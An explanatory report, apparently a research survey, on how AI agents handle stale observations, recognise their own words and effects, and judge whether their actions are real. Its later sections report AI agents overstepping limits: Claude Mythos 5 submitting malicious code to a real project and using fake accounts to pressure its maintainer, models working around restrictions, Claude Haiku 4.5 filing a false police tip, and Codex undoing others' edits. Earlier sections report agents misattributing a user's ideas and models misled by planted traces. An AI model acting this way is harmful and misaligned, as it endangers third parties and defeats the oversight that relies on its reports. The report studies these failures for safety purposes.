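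The claims are advisory, so an agent can still write to a file that another has claimed. If two agents edit the same file, AgentRoom merges their changes character by character so that neither loses text. The merged changes can still be incompatible, for example if one agent changes the arguments a function takes while the other writes code that uses the old ones.

Across four programming tasks and three models, single agents gave up early in 31% of runs, typically leaving one unfinished file, while pairs using AgentRoom gave up early in 5%. This isn't direct evidence about stale observations, because a single agent has no partner to change its files.

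A more relevant comparison used one task, building financial accounting software with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two agents with separate copies, merged at the end | 0.456 |
| One agent | 0.544 |
| Two agents sharing files | 0.575 |
| Two agents sharing files, told to coordinate | 0.588 |
| Two agents with AgentRoom | 0.669 |

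AgentRoom clearly beat merging separate copies. The score rose from 0.588 to 0.669 with the coordination tools, but that gain could be due to chance. With more agents, the score fell to 0.553 for three and 0.489 for four.

Claiming a file doesn't protect an agent from changes to other files it has read. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with STORM, which gives every file a version number. When an agent tries to save an edit, STORM checks whether any file the agent read has since changed. If so, it rejects the edit, returns the current text of the file being edited and lists the other files that have changed.

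The STORM evaluation had agents rewrite the code of 16 Python libraries. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests, compared with 63.8% for agents working in separate copies of the code and 66.4% for a single agent. With the other two models, STORM also beat separate copies but did slightly worse than a single agent. If every test counts equally, which gives more weight to libraries with more tests, STORM did best with all three models.

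Some coding tools already include a simpler check. According to finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, before Claude Code allows an edit, it checks whether the file has changed since the model last read it. But a check on edits wouldn't have helped in the shop example, because the agent only answered a question.

### What belongs in the harness and what in the model

The harness is well suited to detecting changes because it can compare hashes or version numbers without using the model. Concord's results suggest that the harness should also supply the new text, because an agent that receives only an alert may not open the file.

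The harness can also record who made each change, which matters when people and agents work on the same thing. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten designers shared a canvas with an agent that couldn't distinguish their edits from its own. The agent sometimes misinterpreted or reversed their work, and they became reluctant to step in.

Deciding what a change means is harder to automate. In SWE-Touch, a harness could have shown the agent which lines the user had changed, but the agent would still have needed to work out that those lines were wrong. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents often detected that a bug was fixed but edited the code anyway. Better training would help with both problems, for example by rewarding a model for checking whether a change is needed and for leaving working code alone.

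Some stale information needs work from both the harness and the model. Suppose the shop's agent has written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" in its plan, and the configuration file then changes. Concord would correct the text the agent had read from the file but not the plan. A harness could flag the plan if it recorded which files the plan depended on, but the model would still have to work out what else in the plan needed to change.

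## Whether agents can tell their own effects from those of others

An agent that finds a changed file may need to know who changed it. If its own edit broke a program, the agent should fix that edit, but if a colleague made the change on purpose, undoing it would destroy the colleague's work.

People rarely have to think about whether they caused something. Someone who knocks a cup off a table knows without checking that it didn't fall by itself. Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency.

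### Prediction and inference in people

In the comparator model, the brain makes a copy, called an efference copy, of each command it sends to the muscles. It uses the copy to predict what the person is about to see and feel, then compares the prediction with what the senses detect. If the two match, the person experiences the result as their own doing.

On the rival account, people work out afterwards whether they caused something, much as they would work out whether someone else did. They use cues such as what they had intended and who else was present. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (*The experience of agency*, 2013) argue that the brain combines both processes and gives more weight to the more reliable cues.

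Experiments support the combination of prediction and later adjustment. When people press a key that produces a tone, they perceive the press and the tone as closer together in time than they were. If the tone usually follows the press, the perceived time of the press shifts even when no tone sounds, which implies that the brain predicts the tone. If the tone follows less often, the shift occurs only when the tone sounds, so the brain must be adjusting the perceived time afterwards.

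Psychologists also distinguish the feeling of agency, which is automatic, from the judgment of agency, a conscious conclusion about who did what. *The Forward Model*, a review of how the brain controls movement, notes that a comparator can't explain the judgment by itself, because people also rely on context and beliefs.

### What an AI agent has instead

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) describe efference copies as a way for animals to separate their own effects from outside events. They say such mechanisms are not central to current AI development. ANTE trained coding agents to predict whether a command would succeed. This comes close to a comparator, but the training rewarded correct predictions, not correct judgments about who caused the result.

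The tool calls in a language-model agent's transcript give it a log of its actions. The log shows what the agent requested, but not everything the commands did.

The prompt also contains role labels, which separate the model's turns from user messages and tool results. The harness adds these labels, so a developer can write text into the model's turn (called prefilling). Those words then carry the model's label even though the model did not generate them.

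Finally, the model may retain traces of what it was about to say. If the internal activations it stores for later steps include its intended reply, it could compare that reply with the one in the transcript.

An agent that uses such evidence to identify its own words, body or effects shows functional self-attribution. Researchers can test for this by observing what the agent does, but these tests can't establish whether the agent has any feeling of control.

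### Words that someone else inserted

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models could recognize words they had not chosen. The model read a sentence and had to reply with the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

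A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" is an unlikely reply, or by consulting a trace of its earlier intention. To find out which, Lindsey planted a false trace:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about bread, and subtract the average for other words. The remaining pattern represents the concept of bread.
2. Add this pattern to the model's activations while it processes the sentence, before the inserted reply.
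3. Ask again whether the model meant to say "bread".

The model now more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the inserted reply didn't have this effect. Lindsey also ran comparison trials with the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the concept had to match the reply.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, showed the strongest effect. The experiment is good evidence that these models consult something like an earlier intention. It also shows that a planted trace of such an intention can mislead them, since it made them claim as their own a word that Lindsey had inserted.

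Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". After answering, the model had to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They were able to change that report both from yes to no and from no to yes.

When the researchers started the answer with "Haggis is", the model usually detected the insertion. They then replaced the information it had stored about the prompt with that from another prompt, which asked for a description of haggis. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported an insertion was between 56% and 99% before the swap. Afterwards, it fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

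In the opposite test, the model chose its own topic and correctly reported that nobody had started its answer. After a similar swap, it wrongly reported an insertion. The swap caused this error for all eight topics tested, though for some it had to come at the right time.

Part of this result has a simpler explanation. The stored information includes the question as well as any plan for answering it. After the second swap, the model might have detected only that an answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis. But this doesn't explain how it detected the original insertion, because haggis is a good answer to "think of a food".

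The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict, so the model seems to make this judgment afterwards and only when a verdict is needed. This is closer to the rival account than to a comparator that runs during every action.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found an automatic response to self-written text. Each of five models was more certain about the next token when processing its own answers than another model's. This effect was roughly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion. It depends partly on an internal signal of how surprising each new token is, but changing only the stored information related to that signal didn't affect the model's explicit verdict on whether it wrote the text. The automatic response and the explicit verdict seem to be separate, much like the feeling and judgment of agency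 in people.

Neither study tested a model in the middle of a long task. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that an agent's own text alternates with files and tool output in such tasks, and they say they don't know how well recognition works in those conditions.

### Tampering that nobody mentions

The models in those experiments had to answer a direct question about their words. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested whether models would mention tampering without being asked. While a model answered a factual question, software replaced every "the" in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models.

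After a replacement, all 19 models became less certain about what came next. But this doesn't show that they recognized the tampering, because strange text is harder to continue no matter who wrote it.

In 1–46% of replies, depending on the model, the AI remarked that a word was out of place, and in fewer than 0.1% overall it said that a word had been switched. In most replies, it became incoherent, repeated itself or fixated on the odd word.

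Some models claimed responsibility for the inserted words. Gemma 3 27B explained one with "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write something else. Another Qwen model blamed a typo in the user's question. If a model relies on role labels, it is reasonable for it to guess that it made a mistake and apologize, since the odd word appears in its own turn and models do make mistakes.

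The test also made a correct explanation hard to write, because the software kept replacing "the" as the model tried to describe the problem, and each answer could have at most 256 tokens. Cetoli didn't test the strongest current models, which may do better.

### Finding the right reflection

A robot has a similar problem when it sees its body in a mirror. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) put vision-language models in control of a simulated humanoid that couldn't see its own body directly. The model had to use a mirror to find out the body's color, then walk to whichever of three cubes matched it. It could move forward or backward, turn by 30 degrees, or end the episode by choosing a cube. Each episode lasted up to 100 steps.

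The researchers ran 21 episodes for each model in each condition. The table shows how many ended with the correct cube. Choosing at random would give about 7 correct episodes.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and a false statement | Mirror and other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
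| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Some scores are below 7 because an episode counted as a failure if the model never chose a cube. Without a mirror, the right response was to keep exploring, since the prompt told the model not to choose while it was uncertain. Claude instead named a color in all 21 of these episodes without evidence, so its 11 correct choices could be luck.

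The condition with other robots comes closest to testing whether an agent can use its actions to identify itself. One to six other robots moved around the room, sometimes in the same color as the agent's body. They were visible directly and in the mirror, so the agent had to work out which reflection was its own.

Moving is a good way for an agent to find out which robot in a mirror is its own reflection. Suppose the mirror shows a red robot and a blue one. The agent steps backward, and the red reflection moves away while the blue one turns. If the agent is blue, the red robot must have moved backward by coincidence. If such a coincidence happens one time in four, the chance of three in a row is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so a few deliberate movements would usually be enough to tell.

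Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 15 episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 14 each. These scores are clearly better than chance. The other five models chose correctly in 4 to 8 episodes.

The successful models may have identified themselves without relying on movement. A robot that faces a mirror squarely sees its reflection straight ahead and facing back, so the reflection's position can be enough to identify it. Ziliotto and colleagues measured whether the mirror had been in view before the choice and whether the model ever named the right color, but not whether the model moved in order to test a reflection.

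The harness also made such a test harder. At each step, the model received the current image and a short text history, but not the previous image. It therefore had to rely on its own written description of the earlier view to tell which reflection had moved with it.

Some models seem to have had more trouble settling on an answer, or acting on it, than finding the right reflection, so a failed episode doesn't always mean that the model mistook another robot for itself. Ministral chose the right cube in 7 of the 8 episodes it finished, but didn't finish the other 13. GPT-5.1 finished every episode and named the correct color at some point in 16 of them, but chose the right cube in only 8.

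Claude's accuracy fell most when the system prompt falsely stated the robot's color. It chose correctly in only 3 of 21 episodes, although the mirror was in view in all of them. GPT-5.1 chose correctly in 11 episodes with or without the false statement. Claude apparently gave the statement more weight than the reflection, much as coding agents followed outdated instruction files that contradicted the code.

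In a final condition, clutter blocked parts of the reflections, and the model had to report its color instead of choosing a cube. Claude did best again, with 10 correct answers. But the prompt only included instructions to explore the room and observe the other robots, so an unclear task may partly explain low scores.

### Whose idea it was

An agent also has to keep track of where its ideas came from. Wu, Li and colleagues' *XYEval* (2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions from a user to existing benchmark tasks. The suggestions lowered scores considerably. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

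The researchers then used a language model to check how agents described these suggestions while fixing software bugs. The model collected statements in which an agent attributed an idea to itself ("I think") or to someone else ("the user suggested"), then identified those that referred to the wrong suggestion. As a control, the researchers repeated this on runs where the user had made no such suggestion.

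Both models tested presented the suggestion as their own idea more than twice as often when the user had made it. In one task, a user wrongly blamed Django's login forms for failing to clean up usernames. Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". In another task, it called the user's suggestion its "gut feeling".

The control matters because an agent can sometimes arrive at the same wrong idea alone. The increase shows that the user's advice affected how the agents described their reasoning, but they may still have known where the idea came from, just as a person who accepts a colleague's theory can say "I think" and remember whose theory it was. Researchers could test this directly by asking the agent afterwards who first suggested the idea, since the user's message is still in the transcript.

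Even if an agent knows the source of a mistake, the way it describes the mistake can mislead the user. A user who reads "my initial theory was wrong" may not realize that the mistake was in their own request, and may repeat it.

Agents also sometimes don't tell the user that they disagree. In simulated customer service conversations, Gemini models recognized the problem with the user's suggestion in most runs, but in 23–34% of those runs they didn't mention it to the user.

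### A broken test with two possible causes

Assigning blame is harder when two people or agents change the same program. Suppose a shop's code contains this function:

```
def discount(price, rate):
    return price * (1 - rate)
```

In the function `discount`, a rate of 0.1 means 10%. The agent changes the function to divide the rate by 100, so that 10 means 10%, and updates every existing call. Meanwhile, a colleague edits the checkout page, replacing code that multiplied the total by 0.9 with `discount(total, 0.1)`.

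A test checks that an order of $20 costs $18 after the discount. It passed before either edit and now fails, because the checkout charges $19.98. The error points to the colleague's line, so the agent might blame the colleague. The colleague might blame the agent for changing the function. The way to find out is to run the test on four versions of the code:

| Agent's edit | Colleague's edit | Price | Test |
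|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $18.00 | Passes |
| Yes | No | $18.00 | Passes |
| No | Yes | $18.00 | Passes |
| Yes | Yes | $19.98 | Fails |

The test fails only when both edits are present. The agent can fix the failure by changing the colleague's 0.1 to 10, but should tell the colleague why. If the test had failed on the version with only the agent's edit and passed on the version with only the colleague's, the agent's edit would have been enough to cause the failure. The agent should build these versions in a separate copy of the project to avoid disturbing the colleague's files.

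To build them, the agent first has to separate its own edits from those of others. It can compare the current code with the starting version and exclude the changes recorded in its own log. Whatever remains probably came from someone else, but some of it may be an indirect effect of the agent's actions. For example, a formatting program that the agent ran may have rewritten files the agent never opened.

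Git records who committed each change to a project, but it doesn't record an author for uncommitted changes. The recorded name can also be misleading if the agent commits its work through the user's account.

A test failure is "pre-existing" only if the test already failed on the original code, before the agent changed anything. In this example, calling the failure pre-existing would be false, because the test passed on the original code. An agent that didn't run the tests at the start can still check by running them on a saved copy of the original code. Until it does, it should say that it doesn't know whether the failure is pre-existing.

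If a test is unreliable, running it once may not be enough to tell whether an agent's edit caused a failure. A test that fails at random one time in five will pass three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). If it passes three times before the edit and fails after it, the agent could wrongly blame the edit.

Agents can also mishandle changes without blaming anyone. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that whenever someone changed, added or moved files while Codex was working, Codex undid the changes as "clean up". This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish the cause. Codex might have mistaken the changes for its own leftovers, or recognized that they weren't its own and assumed they were unwanted.

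If the first explanation is right, a log of the agent's edits would help. If the second is right, the harness could require the agent to ask before undoing anything that isn't in its log. Another user on the forum suggested giving the agent its own branch, a separate line of changes that people can review before merging.

Existing benchmarks can overlook such mistakes. SWE-Touch included unannounced edits but scored only the final code, so an agent could blame the wrong person and still get full marks. Researchers could also score the explanation by adding a known edit while the agent works, running the four-version comparison, asking the agent what caused the failure, and checking its answer against the test results.

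## Whether agents know that their actions are real

An agent can know that it submitted a form without knowing whether anyone will read it. Developers often test agents on copies of real websites and networks, and a good copy returns the same text as the original. For example, an agent that books a hotel room on a practice site might receive the reply "Booking confirmed". The live site would send the same reply but also charge a customer.

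In the belief formula from the first section, Z is the same for both sites, so the agent can't use the reply to work out which one it is on. Even a cue twice as common on practice sites as on real ones would raise the agent's belief that the site is a practice copy only from 50% to 67%, if it had no other evidence.

### Cues that fit both possibilities

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is the source of most of the cues in the table. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had found a software developer on GitHub, a site where people publish code. The developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real and collected the arguments it gave.

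| Cue | What an agent might conclude | Why the cue is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states that there is no internet access | Everything within reach is simulated | Whoever set up the network may have made a mistake |
| The project includes instructions for an AI coding tool | An AI runs the account | Many human developers use such tools |
| The project's topic matches the exercise | The organizers planted it | The agent found it by searching for that topic |
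| The account approves its own changes within a minute | A script is imitating a developer | People who work alone with AI tools do this too |
| The clock shows 2026 | The date is invented | It was 2026 |
| The site has a valid security certificate | The site is real | A simulator can print the result of a successful check |

Mythos 5 mentioned the AI tool instructions in 90% of its answers. In 34% of its answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the developer must be part of the exercise. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that attacking the developer was the intended solution.

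In one of AISI's simulated tests, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded from GitHub's certificate that it had reached the real GitHub. In another run, it dismissed the certificate as part of the simulation.

### Mistake or disposition

An agent that harms someone outside its test may have done so only because it mistook that person for part of the test. Or it might have acted the same way even if it had known the truth.

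Let p be the share of runs in which the agent concludes that its target is real. Let r be the rate at which it attacks in those runs, and s the rate in all the others. The overall rate is

p × r + (1 − p) × s

If the harm comes from a mistake about whether the target is real, the agent will rarely attack when it believes the target is real. Suppose it attacks 90% of the time when it believes the target is not real, and telling it that the target is real raises the chance that it believes so from 20% to 90%. The attack rate should then fall from about 72% to about 9%. If the agent is disposed to attack either way, the rate stays at 90% whatever it concludes.

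An unchanged rate is evidence of a disposition only if the agent took in the information, so researchers also have to check what it concluded. A disposition and a mistaken belief can also occur together. An agent may reason toward whichever conclusion lets it continue. Its belief is then mistaken, but if researchers correct one argument, it will find another.

### Replaying the July incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

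In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In August, AISI still couldn't tell to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

AISI (2026) returned to that question in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a post that accompanies the study by Järviniemi and colleagues. The researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They gave the model the kind of summary that a harness writes to replace a long history, so they could change what the model knew by editing the summary. The original summary described real people with words such as "persona", and the researchers first replaced these words with neutral ones.

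They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was live. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications, or 225 per model. Simulation software generated the tool results, so nothing reached the internet. They counted a replay as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

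The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate, and it continued the attack in every replay even with all 16 in place. But when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model evidently continued the attack even though it could draw the right conclusion from the summary.

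An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. That is still too many, but the drop suggests that Mythos 5 responded far more to a rule than to the facts that made the rule necessary. In the July test, AISI had not told the agents to avoid targeting people online.

The replays don't completely rule out a mistake. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers also asked about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. It may have started with the right conclusion and then reasoned its way to the wrong one. The evidence didn't support this change, so it looks more like reasoning toward a convenient answer than an ordinary error.

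Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm a real person. For three of the five, this mismatch almost disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on the question's wording.

### How eight models behaved in new scenarios

The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether the behavior was specific to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't try.

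| Model | Attempted delivery (% of runs) | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
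| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not carry over to a live network. The attacks were still outside its instructions.

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that it probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its invalid arguments always supported continuing with the task. Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the model to have engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty.

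XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether newer models did better because their training improved or because they were aware of being evaluated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models have become safer or better at recognizing safety tests.

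### Three mistakes that weren't alike

Anthropic had already investigated similar incidents in its own tests, where a setup error had left the models connected to the internet although their prompts said they had no access. In July, Anthropic stated that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew that explanation. Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, and three models responded differently.

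- **Mythos 5** had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it go ahead significantly less often.
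- **An internal research model** spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a full replica. It stopped when it discovered the error, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

Opus 4.7 comes closest to having made an honest mistake, which was about permission. It already knew the company was real, so telling it that wouldn't have helped. The two investigations together suggest that Mythos 5 has a strong bias toward continuing, but that sufficiently blunt information can overcome it. AISI's 16 clarifications apparently weren't blunt enough, though the two sets of edits concerned different incidents and aren't directly comparable.

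### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Agents can also affect real people during tasks unrelated to hacking. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026).

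CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. That was 81 days after the tip. The site had marked the tip as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Haiku's task made the confusion easy, because inventing an example for a tip form naturally means inventing a tip, and the task didn't distinguish between practicing on a page and using it. Haiku's actions are consistent with mistaking the form for a practice page or with never considering who would read the tip.

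Anderson also describes a case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Whether the website was real matters less here, because an agent can stop before submitting a form without knowing where it goes. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, found that in most of the cases it covered, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

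### What written reasoning shows about belief

Both investigations relied heavily on the reasoning that models write before they act. This reasoning is useful evidence, but a statement such as "this is a simulation" can be a conclusion, a working assumption or a justification for something the model would have done anyway.

Anthropic tested the statements Mythos 5 made during Anthropic's own incident by showing separate copies of the model the same tool results without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system, so something else in the run had affected the model's interpretation. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activations weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed.

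An agent's reasoning can still reveal a good deal about its disposition. On several occasions, Mythos 5 noticed signs of the real internet and reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. This is more informative than its claims about simulation, because it shows that its plan did not depend on whether the environment was real.

The chance that the target was real should have made a difference. An agent that is 90% sure its target is simulated still has a one in ten chance of harming a real person if it attacks. On average, the attack is worthwhile only if that harm is less than nine times as large as the benefit of completing the exercise, which here was to find a piece of test data.

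Taking such statements at face value also weakens oversight. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI's models have sometimes shown the same belief while doing real work inside the company. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real.

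### Labels, isolation and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent which systems are real. The harness or its operator can often find out where a request is going, which the agent can't reliably infer from the reply. But a label written by hand can be wrong, as it was when Anthropic's prompts said there was no internet access, and a false "simulation" label is worse than none. Mythos 5's behavior also shows that a true label may not be enough. Stating what the agent may access or change would help more, since Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorization and Mythos 5 mostly obeyed an explicit prohibition.

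Cutting off live internet access works whatever the agent believes. But it stops agents from downloading tools, which is why AISI had opened the connection, and it makes tests less realistic. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing, so Anthropic added a second barrier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*: a classifier that detects when a model unexpectedly obtains internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But an agent that books hotels for customers needs the live web, so isolation can't protect people from its mistakes.

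The remaining option is to train agents to act as if their actions have real effects. An agent with this habit could still attack a practice network that its instructions put in scope, but it would not attack strangers, even if it were nearly sure they were simulated. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, although it did not identify a single cause of the problem.

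The result is hard to verify if models behave better when they suspect a test. One approach would be to repeat AISI's replays with the trained agent. If the training worked, the agent's attack rate should stay at zero however real the target seems. Mythos 5's rate also stayed the same, but above zero.
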